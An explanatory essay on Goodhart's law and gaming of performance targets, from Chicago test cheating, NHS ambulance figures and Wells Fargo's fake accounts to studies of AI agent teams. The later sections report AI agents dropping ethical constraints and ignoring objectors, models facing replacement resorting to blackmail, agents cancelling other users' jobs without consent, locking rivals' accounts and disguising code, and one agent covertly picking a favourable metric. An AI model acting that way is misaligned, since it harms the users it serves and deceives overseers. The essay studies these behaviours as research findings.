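Until 1996, Chicago's public schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a yearly multiple-choice test, mainly to show teachers and parents how a child was doing. A new chief executive then attached consequences to the scores. A school where fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation. If it did not improve, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign all its staff. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics to move up.

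In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who had changed pupils' test answers or supplied them. They had each pupil's answer to every question for grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000, covering about 1,000 classes per grade each year.

Their first sign of cheating was a jump in scores that did not last, since pupils learn nothing from an altered answer sheet. They ranked each class from 0 to 1 by its average gain this year, ranked it again by the same pupils' gain next year, and calculated

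SCORE = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks in the middle both years scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71, out of a possible 2.

The second sign was an unusual pattern of answers within a class. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of answers for many pupils, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. They also checked how similar the answers were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated on a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

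Suspicious answers can appear by chance, and so can a jump and a slump in scores. Over most of the range of suspiciousness, the two were almost unrelated, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with a jump and a slump rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt counted that excess as cheating, and it came to between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent of classes a year, depending on where they set the cutoffs. The true figure is probably higher, because when they simulated a teacher who corrects six answers for half the class, their method detected fewer than 60 per cent of cases. It wrongly flagged a simulated good teacher with the same gains only 2 per cent of the time.

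In spring 2002 Chicago retested more than 100 classes a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. Jacob and Levitt had chosen the groups in advance. The table shows each group's average gain in reading since the previous year. The typical class in the city gained 14.3 points over the same period. The figures for the random group combine reading and mathematics.

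| Group of classes | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The first group's extra gains disappeared. The second group is more worrying because those pupils had learned only about half as much as usual, and their altered scores hid this. A school relying on those scores would have had no reason to help them.

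In classes one standard deviation below average, each of the two reforms also raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, from a base of 1.1 per cent. Classes well above average, which had little to fear from probation, showed no significant change. Teachers were most likely to cheat for pupils slightly below the national norm, for whom a few extra correct answers could make the most difference to the school's standing.

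This is the adversarial variant, and more exactly a cobra effect, because the reward gave staff a reason to raise scores in ways unrelated to learning. It is less clear whether the policy did Chicago more harm than good. Jacob and Levitt cite several studies in which such accountability rules seem to have raised achievement. They also cite evidence that schools moved teaching time away from untested subjects and placed more pupils in special education. In their view, ordinary safeguards, such as those used for university entrance tests, could greatly reduce the altering of answer sheets at fairly low cost. Those safeguards would not restore the teaching time taken from untested subjects.

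### Ambulances that arrived in eight minutes

The English health service is a better test of the overall effect, because the other countries of the United Kingdom had similar services but did not copy its methods. From 2001 the English government gave each hospital zero to three stars, mainly for meeting a few key targets, and it added ambulance services in 2002. National newspapers printed the results. In the first year 12 hospitals got no stars, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called the English system "targets and terror". Scotland and Wales set targets but chose not to publish rankings.

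All four UK countries adopted the same ambulance target, Scotland and Northern Ireland later than England and Wales. Crews had to reach 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found that 3 of 32 English services met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 in 2004–05. In the mid-2000s Scotland and Wales were still below 60 per cent. The Welsh government lowered its target to 65 per cent and then to 60, but the service missed those too.

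English services made these gains only where their star ratings depended on them. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target, and each year only one service reached 75 per cent of them within that time. The ratings gave a little weight to a slower standard for those calls, 14 minutes in towns and 19 in rural areas, but the number of services meeting it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 in 2003–04. This looks like the displacement that the multitask model predicts, though on a modest scale.

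Inspectors found the gaming by plotting how many calls each service had answered at each response time. The count should decline unevenly as times get longer, with no abrupt change at eight minutes. In some services it rose to a spike just before eight minutes and then dropped sharply. The inspectors fitted a trend to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00, projected it over the following minute and compared the forecast with the actual number. They concluded that around a third of services had "corrected" the times of late arrivals by hand.

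The inspectors estimated that the most extreme corrections improved a service's result by at most 6 per cent, whereas results had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999. Most of the gain therefore remains after allowing for this form of gaming. But services had other ways to make their results look better. Each decided what counted as life-threatening, and the share of calls in that category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50. Staff at many services alleged that controllers reclassified calls to suit the response time. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once, but an audit in 2006 found that six of 31 services had recorded times inaccurately, and that some had changed a call's category after the job was over. The Wiltshire service, one of the worst offenders in the first investigation, altered nearly 600 urgent response times in 2005 and 2006, after its leadership had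 changed at least twice.

The target was meant to save lives, and the government expected it to save up to 1,800 a year. That was a reasonable hope. In Scottish records of patients whose hearts had stopped, only 6 per cent of those reached within 14 minutes left hospital alive. Researchers estimated that this would have risen to 8 per cent if crews had reached them within eight minutes, and to 10 per cent within five. But the star ratings did not include survival, so we cannot tell from them how many lives the faster responses saved. Staff complained that reaching a patient in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if the patient survived. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls in time.

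The changed times and the reclassified calls are both adversarial effects. The move to the towns, if it happened, raised the share of calls that crews reached within eight minutes without falsifying anything, but it disadvantaged people whom crews were unlikely to reach in time anyway. Bevan and Hamblin describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and fairness that the target's designers probably did not intend.

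### Waiting lists on either side of a border

Hospitals had to cut waits for planned treatment, and in March 2003 almost nobody in England was reported to have waited more than 12 months for a first planned admission. Bevan and Hood put the share at 10 per cent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. In English emergency departments, the reported share of patients who stayed longer than the four-hour target fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004.

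Hospitals gamed their targets too. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were sure of treating them within four hours. Others met a target for moving patients from trolleys to beds by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Auditors reported in 2001 that nine hospital organisations had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The following year, they spot-checked 41 organisations and found deliberate misreporting at three.

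The most serious harm came from a hospital that met its target without falsifying its figures. It had to see new eye patients quickly, so it cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which no target covered. The teacher in Holmström and Milgrom's example neglects class discussion for the same reason. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of the cancellations and delays, which is probably an underestimate. The hospital's waiting times were correct, so no audit of them could have found the problem.

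Patient surveys give a partial check on the four-hour figures. In the survey for 2002–03, 69 per cent of patients said that the hospital had dealt with them within four hours. Two years later 77 per cent said so, while the official figure was 96 per cent. If both surveys are right, hospitals had become faster but also exaggerated their speed.

Comparisons with Scotland also suggest that the English regime reduced long waits. In 2008 Carol Propper and colleagues compared changes in long waits in the two countries before and after the regime began. England improved relative to Scotland whether or not they used the published figures, which left out many Scottish patients, though the size of the difference varied. Their second study, in 2010, found no apparent decline in other parts of care or in patients' health on leaving hospital. England's health budget grew quickly in these years, which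 matters when comparing it with other parts of the world, but Bevan and Hamblin cite work showing that differences in total funding do not explain the gap between the UK countries.

Bevan and Hood were more cautious. They concluded that it was unknown how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the figures and many came from the organisations being assessed. Three years later, Bevan and Hamblin were more willing to credit the targets. But Hamblin worked for the Healthcare Commission, which ran the ratings in their last years, and Bevan had been on secondment to its predecessor, according to LSE's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*. Those ties make Propper's studies more important. Together, the evidence makes it likely that England gained on balance from its waiting-time targets, even after allowing for the gaming and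 the harm to patients at the eye clinic.

Much of the ratings' effect came from embarrassment. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in Wisconsin in which the researcher Judith Hibbard and colleagues rated hospitals on the quality of their care. Hospitals whose ratings were published in the local newspaper did significantly more to improve than those that received their ratings privately or not at all. Their managers acted to protect the hospitals' reputations. They did not expect to lose patients, and market shares hardly moved.

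New York State has published death rates after heart bypass surgery since 1989, and most of the improvement came from hospitals that the reports named as poor performers. By 1992 the state had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate in the country. Critics argue that publication also gave surgeons a reason to turn away the most difficult patients. That would be a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent picks favourable cases. Turning patients away would lower a hospital's death rate without making anyone healthier, so we can't tell from the death rate alone how much surgery improved.

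### The price of closing a deal this quarter

In the public services, researchers could detect gaming but struggled to estimate its cost. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) could estimate it for a leading seller of business software, because the gaming there took the form of discounts.

The company paid commission at a rate that rose with a salesperson's total sales in the period. Suppose, for example, that the rate is 5 per cent on the first $1 million in a quarter and 10 per cent after that. A seller who closes one $1 million deal in each of two quarters earns $50,000 twice, or $100,000. Closing both in one quarter earns the seller $50,000 plus $100,000, or $150,000. The seller therefore gains even by offering the second customer a 10 per cent discount to sign early. The commission on that deal is then $90,000, which brings the seller's total to $140,000. Compared with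 closing the deals in separate quarters, the company receives $100,000 less from the customer and pays the seller $40,000 more.

*The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) describes Larkin's data, which covered close to 8,000 deals made by 412 salespeople over seven years, averaging around $350,000 each. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the seller would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. He then estimated how much extra discount sellers gave when the timing suited them. The mispricing cost the company 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue. Larkin also checked whether the company was charging different customers different prices, but this did not explain the pattern.

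The customers and contracts were real, but sellers who knew the formula chose the dates and prices that paid them most. This is again an adversarial effect, caused more by the shape of the pay scheme than by a poor choice of measure. A constant commission rate would have removed the reason to bunch deals.

The 6 to 8 per cent measures only the cost of the gaming. Kwak, who used to work in the industry, notes that rising commissions may make people work harder, or may attract overconfident sellers who work harder than their real chances justify. If either effect is large enough, the company could still gain overall. Larkin's estimate does not settle whether it did, because he had no period with flat commissions for comparison.

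Evidence from shops suggests that rewarded targets can produce real extra effort. *Kinks as Goals* (Kuhn and Yu, 2025) studied small retail sales teams whose pay combined a lump-sum bonus with several points at which the commission rate jumped. On days when a team had a bonus or a jump within reach, it sold more on average. The teams' sales also clustered at the points where the rate jumped. Under standard theory, sales should seldom stop exactly there, because the next sale pays more than the last. Kuhn and Yu conclude that the teams treated these points as goals in themselves. Shop teams usually have less control over prices and dates than someone negotiating a $350,000 contract, which may be why the same kind of scheme looks better here.

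Managers are supposed to watch agents on the principal's behalf, but they may also game targets of their own. One of Kwak's readers, with 25 years in business software, objected that salespeople seldom have the authority to give discounts of 30 per cent, and blamed executives chasing quarterly results. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, found similar behaviour among sales managers in records from 244 firms. Sales managers usually have a quota for the whole team. A manager who is close to meeting it has a personal reason to keep a poor performer, since even a few more sales will help, and to lower that person's quota. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13 to 15 per cent of the cases in which managers kept poor performers or adjusted their quotas.

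### Piece rates at Safelite

The clearest success comes from Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995 it switched its installers from hourly pay to pay per windscreen fitted, with a guaranteed minimum. The company introduced the change in stages over 19 months, and the economist Edward Lazear followed about 3,000 workers through it. He had records for the same people under both systems, so he could separate changes in each person's work from changes in who worked there.

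Lazear reported in 2000 that output per worker had risen by 44 per cent. About half of that came from the same people fitting more windscreens. Much of the rest came from piece rates attracting fast installers and giving them a reason to stay. Pay for a given worker rose by around 10 per cent, and the company's profits also rose.

The number of windscreens an installer fits doesn't measure how well they are fitted, so in theory quality should have suffered. But a bad fitting usually shows up soon, as a leak or a crack, and Safelite could trace it to the installer, who had to replace the windscreen unpaid and pay for the glass. The measure therefore stayed close to the goal. An installer also works alone, finishes several jobs a day and has few other duties, which makes this production work in Wilson's sense. Strong incentives can work well under such conditions, as they did at Safelite, but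 few jobs are this simple, and the case offers little guidance on teaching or child protection.

### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo also rewarded volume, but for years it did not make its branches bear the cost of bad sales. It said it aimed to sell existing customers more of the products they needed. To show investors that this was working, it published a "cross-sell metric", the average number of accounts and products per household. The division that ran the branches based sales goals on growth in this metric for everyone from tellers to regional heads. Some senior executives' pay also depended partly on the metric.

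In the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of 2020, the bank admitted that its staff opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts between 2002 and 2016. What employees called "gaming" included forging signatures and creating PINs for debit cards that customers had not requested. Since a new account counted only once it held some money, staff also moved customers' own funds into it without asking, a practice known as "simulated funding". Some replaced the contact details on file to prevent customers from finding out.

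These methods left millions of accounts that had received a single transfer of exactly the minimum opening amount and were then never used. Millions of accounts belonging to customers who did not work for the bank listed a Wells Fargo email address, a false telephone number, or the address of a branch or an employee's home.

The sales plans made the problem grow. Managers set each year's goals above the previous year's sales, and rarely adjusted for the fake and unwanted accounts included in those sales. Suppose customers want 100 products a year from a branch, and its sales goal starts at 110 and rises by 10 per cent a year. To meet the goal, the branch needs 10 unwanted or invented sales in the first year and 61 in the fifth, when the goal reaches 161.

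As a result, the published metric became less reliable. It rose by 0.11 products per household in 2013, and the bank told investors that cross-selling had reached a record. Of that increase, 0.04 came from adding a new type of product to the count, and the rest came from accounts that nobody had used for at least a year. The bank also developed a version that counted only active accounts but never published it, partly because executives feared that investors would ask about past sales practices.

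This case involves two variants of Goodhart's law. The forged accounts are a cobra effect, since staff raised the count in ways unrelated to what customers needed. Employees also talked customers into accounts they never used, which is partly an extremal effect. A household with four products may well have been better served than one with two. But from about 2010, many in the division thought that its branches could not meet the plans with products that customers wanted, and in that range a further product no longer indicated a need.

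The division's leaders, though, chose to let this drift continue. They knew of the practice from 2002, when the bank dismissed a group of employees at a branch in Colorado. In 2004 an internal investigator called it a "growing plague". Regional managers regularly complained that the goals were too high, but the executive in charge refused to change the model fundamentally. She also held up as examples managers who had tolerated the cheating, so promotion spread it much as it had at the literacy charity. Senior leaders told the board that individual employees were to blame. Michels's account, in which leaders protect a measure that makes them look good, fits this case better than a pure Goodhart effect does.

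The bank investigated more than 23,000 employees between 2011 and 2016 and dismissed over 5,300, nearly all of them from the branches. Those who remained faced the same product sales goals, so the misconduct continued until the bank abolished those goals in 2016.

Wells Fargo paid $3 billion to settle the investigations, and its market value fell by about $7.8 billion as the scale of the problem became public. It had wrongly collected millions of dollars in fees and interest, so the gaming almost certainly lost it money overall. The statement of facts that prosecutors negotiated with the bank records the offences in detail but leaves out how many useful accounts the same incentives produced, so it doesn't show whether a modest sales goal would have been profitable.

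### Which cases become known

Anyone who judged targets by the best-known cases would conclude that they nearly always fail, because a bank that sets sensible sales goals does not attract prosecutors and few people write about it. Research on gaming has a similar limit. *How Salespeople Game the System* (Gardner, Wong and Butler, 2025) draws on interviews across several industries to identify eight common types of gaming, such as inventing customers and holding sales back for a later period. The list is useful to a manager designing a bonus plan, but it cannot show how many plans fail, because the study started from cases of gaming.

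Success stories are biased too. Lazear could study Safelite because the company gave him its records, and a company whose new pay scheme had gone badly might have been less willing to share them. Governments also have little reason to look for gaming in results they want to announce. Bevan and Hood compare the lack of systematic audit in England with the Soviet Union, where the officials who supervised factories also wanted good figures, so they ignored or even encouraged the manipulation.

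The most informative studies cover every unit under a scheme, not just those suspected of gaming. Jacob and Levitt did this for Chicago's classes, and the inspectors did it for England's ambulance services. Benson's study of 244 firms comes close, though all were customers of one company that processes sales pay. In these studies gaming is common but far from universal. It appears in around one class in twenty, a third of ambulance services and about a seventh of managers' decisions on poor performers. These rates are not comparable because the units are so different.

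They also miss whatever the method could not detect. When Jacob and Levitt simulated a teacher who corrects three answers for a quarter of the class, their method detected the cheating only 4 per cent of the time. The inspectors' test would have missed an ambulance service that changed a call's category instead of its time. At the eye clinic, an accurate count of completed appointments would not have revealed the harm, which was discovered only because staff had filled in incident forms for a different purpose.

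## Do teams of AI agents drift in the same way?

In a firm, it is hard to separate the effects of dividing up the work from the effects of pay and ambition. This is easier with teams of AI agents. An AI agent is a language model given a role, tools and a task, and companies now combine several of them as managers, specialists and reviewers. If every member of a team is a copy of the same model, researchers can compare the team with a single copy that does the whole job.

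In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a team of agents follows the rules that the AI company Anthropic sets for its models as closely as one agent does. Their main results are for Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, and five of the eight authors work at Anthropic.

### A consultancy and a software team

Ten of the 12 tasks went to a consultancy. In each, a client wanted something like higher profits or lower costs, and the most effective answer could hurt people. Shen and colleagues modelled the tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies, including Wells Fargo over its false accounts. In the team, agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed each other, and a communications director wrote the proposal. The agent working alone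 received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing.

The other two tasks were to write programs, and both went to a software team. A project manager divided each job into tickets, and coding agents worked on these separately and approved each other's work. One program was to recommend news articles. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

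Each result received two scores. For the consultancy, a panel of seven language models graded the proposal's business value from 1 to 7 and also graded how well it kept to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. For the software, Shen and colleagues ran the programs on new data. They used article views and average cost per patient for the business score, and the shares of misinformation and of missed sepsis cases for the other.

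On average, the teams did better than single agents on business and worse on adherence. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on adherence, on a 1–7 scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which score high on adherence and which single agents produced more often. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

To check the graders, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agent's 0.72. Only one person, not an ethics specialist, rated each proposal. But the researchers told the raters to judge what a proposal would do if carried out, so cautious wording is unlikely to explain the difference.

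One client was a bank whose most profitable borrowers were often poorer households and members of minorities who kept extending their loans. The bank wanted 25 per cent more profit from lending within 18 months. The single agent refused to target these borrowers and suggested financial education and clearer fees instead. It scored 2 for business and 7 for adherence. The team proposed looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and selling them loans designed for repeated refinancing. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for adherence.

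The bank got what it asked for, so this team departed from the developer's goal, not the client's. Because each run covered a single task, the experiment can show emergent dysfunction that recurs from run to run, but not drift that builds up over years.

### How the constraints disappeared

In the news task, the team's written goal was to reach 5 million views with its top 50 articles while keeping misinformation below 5 per cent. Shen and colleagues set the view counts so that false articles tended to attract more readers.

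They describe one pair of runs in detail. The single agent wrote a formula that cut an article's score by up to 70 per cent if it looked like misinformation. Its top 50 contained 20 per cent misinformation and drew 2.7 million views. In the team, one agent wrote documentation that named less misinformation as a goal, while another wrote the ranking code, which calculated

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

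With a confidence of 0.8, an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 gets a priority of 0.87, while one with a score of 0.1 gets only 0.31. The code therefore put the most dubious articles first, and the team's top 50 contained 88 per cent misinformation and drew 4.1 million views. Such a formula would make sense in a tool that lists suspicious articles for moderators, so the second agent may have misunderstood its task. Neither agent saw enough of the other's work to notice the contradiction.

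Shen and colleagues found the same pattern more widely in the transcripts. A manager agent splits the task into tickets, and constraints that it leaves out of them tend to disappear. Thirty of the 50 single-agent news programs combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational keywords, while 37 of the 50 team programs relied on the language model alone. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that only projected finances or searched the web did not. The literacy charity overlooked its beginners in a similar way when it divided its goal, although none of these agents had its own target to meet.

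In the consultancy, agents busy with their own tasks also ignored emails from agents that objected, then stopped writing to them. The communications director compiled the proposal from whatever still reached it, so objectors could lose their influence on the proposal without anyone overruling them. Other agents softened their objections into caveats. The bank's proposal, for instance, included a plan to prepare documents defending the scheme to regulators.

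The software agents were too deferential. One devised a strategy that maximised misinformation, then asked the agent in charge of the ranking engine to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer can even make agents less careful, because each assumes that someone else is responsible for the rules.

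These explanations come from reading transcripts, not from experiments that changed one mechanism at a time. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the tasks put business results in conflict with adherence. The business graders marked down proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one, so a team that was merely better at its assigned job would tend to score lower on adherence. That could explain some of the bank's proposal, but it hardly explains a ranking formula that contradicts the team's own documentation.

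Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, with different roles and lines of communication. The gap did not depend strongly on any of these differences.

### Better models and other developers' models

Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. They wanted to separate two ways in which it might improve the scores. It could make single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, or it could reduce the harm done by organising. They fitted

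score = baseline + β₁ × team + β₂ × newer + β₃ × team × newer

where "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The effect of working as a team is β₁ with the older model and β₁ + β₃ with the newer one. If the new model helped everyone equally, β₃ would be zero. The table gives these effects, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Adherence, Opus 4.1 | Adherence, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
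|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the loss of adherence almost disappeared, along with most of the business advantage. In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised adherence by about 0.21 for both single agents and teams, so the gap between them stayed the same. Despite these averages, teams of Opus 4.5 still produced a few proposals with very low adherence in two consultancy tasks, one about a car plant and the other about an election.

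Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed none. This offers limited reassurance, because GPT-4.1 scored low on adherence even when it worked alone, which left its teams little room to score lower. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its teams could barely cooperate. OpenAI also does not train its models on Anthropic's constitution, but when Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models against OpenAI's own published specification, they again found a gap in only some tasks, including one of 1.4 points for the bank.

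No later study repeats this comparison of specification adherence with the models of late 2026, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test related to the unheeded warnings. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one member knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36 per cent. The decisive facts concerned the options rather than ethics, but the groups lost them in a familiar way, as members kept quiet or gave in to the majority.

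Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their first branch of a shared project the same name. If their mistakes overlap as much as those names did, an agent reviewing the work of another copy will often miss the same errors.

### Drift without self-interest

The agents in Shen and colleagues' teams had no pay, career or budget to protect, and nothing they did during a task changed their reward. The models of bonuses and free-riding therefore cannot explain why the teams did worse. Training had made the agents helpful, and Shen and colleagues think that being helpful to other agents made them less willing to refuse. A habit of accommodating colleagues is not an interest that conflicts with the principal's, so the experiment supports the claim that delegation can cause drift without self-interest. It did not measure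 how much self-interest adds to drift in human organisations.

Three months earlier, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) took a different view of such teams. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, they argue that a supervising agent and its sub-agents meet both conditions of the principal-agent problem, unequal information and conflicting goals.

Their case for unequal information is strong. Each sub-agent works from its own instructions and sources, and it usually reports a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. A supervisor could in principle read everything, but a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose track of details in long texts. A supervisor that checked every step would also redo much of the work it had delegated. Better technology might make checking take less effort, but Rauba and colleagues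 reply that if checking took little effort, there would be little reason to delegate.

Rauba and colleagues base their case for conflicting goals on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its principal does not share. They cite simulations in which models that faced replacement resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. An agent that schemes while doing its work is taking hidden action. An agent that behaves well until it has won trust is hiding what type of agent it is, which economists call adverse selection. Rauba and colleagues answer the objection that language models may not be rational in the economist's sense by arguing that developers train them to optimise objectives, so the assumption of rationality suits them better than it suits people.

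Most of this evidence is about models deceiving humans rather than sub-agents deceiving their supervisors. Rauba and colleagues also argue that unequal information does no harm by itself if the agents' goals are fully aligned, because the agents will then report truthfully. The news team is a counterexample. Its documentation and code conflicted because two agents had different information, and nothing suggests that either had a goal to hide.

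One could reply that a narrow task gives an agent a narrow goal, so the interests of a coder and its manager do differ. The principal-agent framework would then still apply, but its recommendations would change. A clearer ticket might have helped the coder that ranked the articles in the wrong order, but a bonus or a penalty would not have.

### Agents that serve different people

Agents do have conflicting goals when they work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user an agent and made the agents share a scarce resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinator serving all the users, and used newer models than Shen and colleagues did. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it is not independent of the company.

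In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value as a coordinator, but 30 per cent as a team whose members could message each other and 7 per cent as a team whose members could not. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of team members that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16.

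Paliskara and colleagues think this probably happened because no agent took responsibility for ranking the jobs. Free-riding explains it less well, since an idle agent saved no effort that it cared about and left its own user's jobs undone. When they added a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models sometimes took charge themselves, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times a run. Those runs usually produced more value overall, but the users whose jobs were cancelled were worse off.

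In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, each urgent patient had an agent. Success meant finding the patient a timely appointment and rebooking anyone who had to move. When the facts about a patient arrived in several calls, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70 per cent of cases, against 85 per cent for the coordinator. For 80 per cent of the patients whom the teams failed, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was not the main reason. The agents often booked these patients for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Telling the agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on facts from other callers raised the success rate across all the clinic's scenarios from about 70 to 95 per cent.

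Sometimes an agent acted before reading a message it needed. In group food orders and travel bookings, the agent that placed the final order had usually been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it had not yet read it. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that Opus 5 teams had got wrong and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. The teams then honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in a rerun without the block.

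Conflict was much sharper in an experiment by Anthropic that gave agents incompatible instructions. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Each soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they locked each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

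Even the truces left room for gaming. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to let a performance contest decide which language to keep. One agent, assigned Rust, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself not to be seen "metric shopping". It was choosing a proxy to suit its own side, much as a division manager might, although it had only an assigned goal and no bonus at stake.

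### Work that a computer can check

A large team of AI agents can split up a task and still achieve its goal. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove, along with the definitions and 47 smaller results from a previous proof. The agents claimed tasks and recorded finished work in a shared database. Early attempts at the previous proof had failed because agents lost track of the state of the project.

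In the proof task, the measure was almost the same as the goal. A program checked every step, and the agents could not make a statement easier to prove by changing what it meant. Bad work was caught quickly, as it was with Safelite's windscreens. But the task had no ethical constraint that the agents might have broken to finish a proof faster, so their success does not show that the problem in the news team has gone away.

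Large teams did much worse on tasks where no program could check the result. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The games were poor whether the agents organised themselves, received set roles or took orders from a chief executive. Yet one measure of teamwork, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the finished project, was much higher for newer models. Agents running two of these models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, achieved this largely by staying out of each other's files, so the figure rose even though they hardly worked together.

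## Can the misalignment be removed entirely?

Several writers argue that some misalignment is inevitable, however good the agents or the measures become, though they do not all mean the same thing by "inevitable". Shen and colleagues' results might suggest that good enough agents would have no misalignment left, because in two of their three kinds of task a newer model closed most of the gap between AI teams and single agents.

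The weakest claim is that a *residual loss* always remains, so the organisation never reaches the first best. A stronger claim is that pursuing the measure *backfires* and leaves the organisation worse off than if it had done nothing. The strongest is that the harm is *unlimited*, meaning that however bad an outcome one names, pursuing the measure can lead to a worse one.

For the firm that paid a bonus for quantity but also wanted quality, even the best bonus rate, 3, left some loss, and a rate of 8 backfired. At 20 the joint gain would be −140, and it would keep falling as the rate rose. But only a firm that ignored its own losses would keep raising the rate, and a measure that counted quality in the right proportion would have caused no loss. Anyone who argues that misalignment is inevitable therefore has to show why the principal cannot choose a better measure or a gentler incentive.

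### Manheim and the good regulator theorem

Manheim makes the broadest argument in his Ribbonfarm essay. He concludes that distortion is inevitable because "all metrics are simplifications, and all people have their own goals". He supports the first premise with Conant and Ashby's theorem, which he takes to mean that perfect regulation requires complete foresight.

Conant and Ashby (1970) prove a narrower result in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. In their set-up, events in a system occur with fixed probabilities, a regulator responds with an action, and the event and action together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this variation by entropy, which is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

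Suppose cold and mild days are equally likely. On a cold day a room reaches 10 degrees without the heater and 20 with it. On a mild day it reaches 20 without the heater and 30 with it. A regulator that turns the heater on only on cold days keeps the room at 20 degrees every day, so the entropy of the room's temperature is zero. This regulator is a "model" of the weather only in the sense that its action depends on the weather by a fixed rule.

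The proof shows that the simplest optimal regulator always follows such a rule. Suppose a regulator's actions in the same state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower the entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. All of an optimal regulator's actions in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome.

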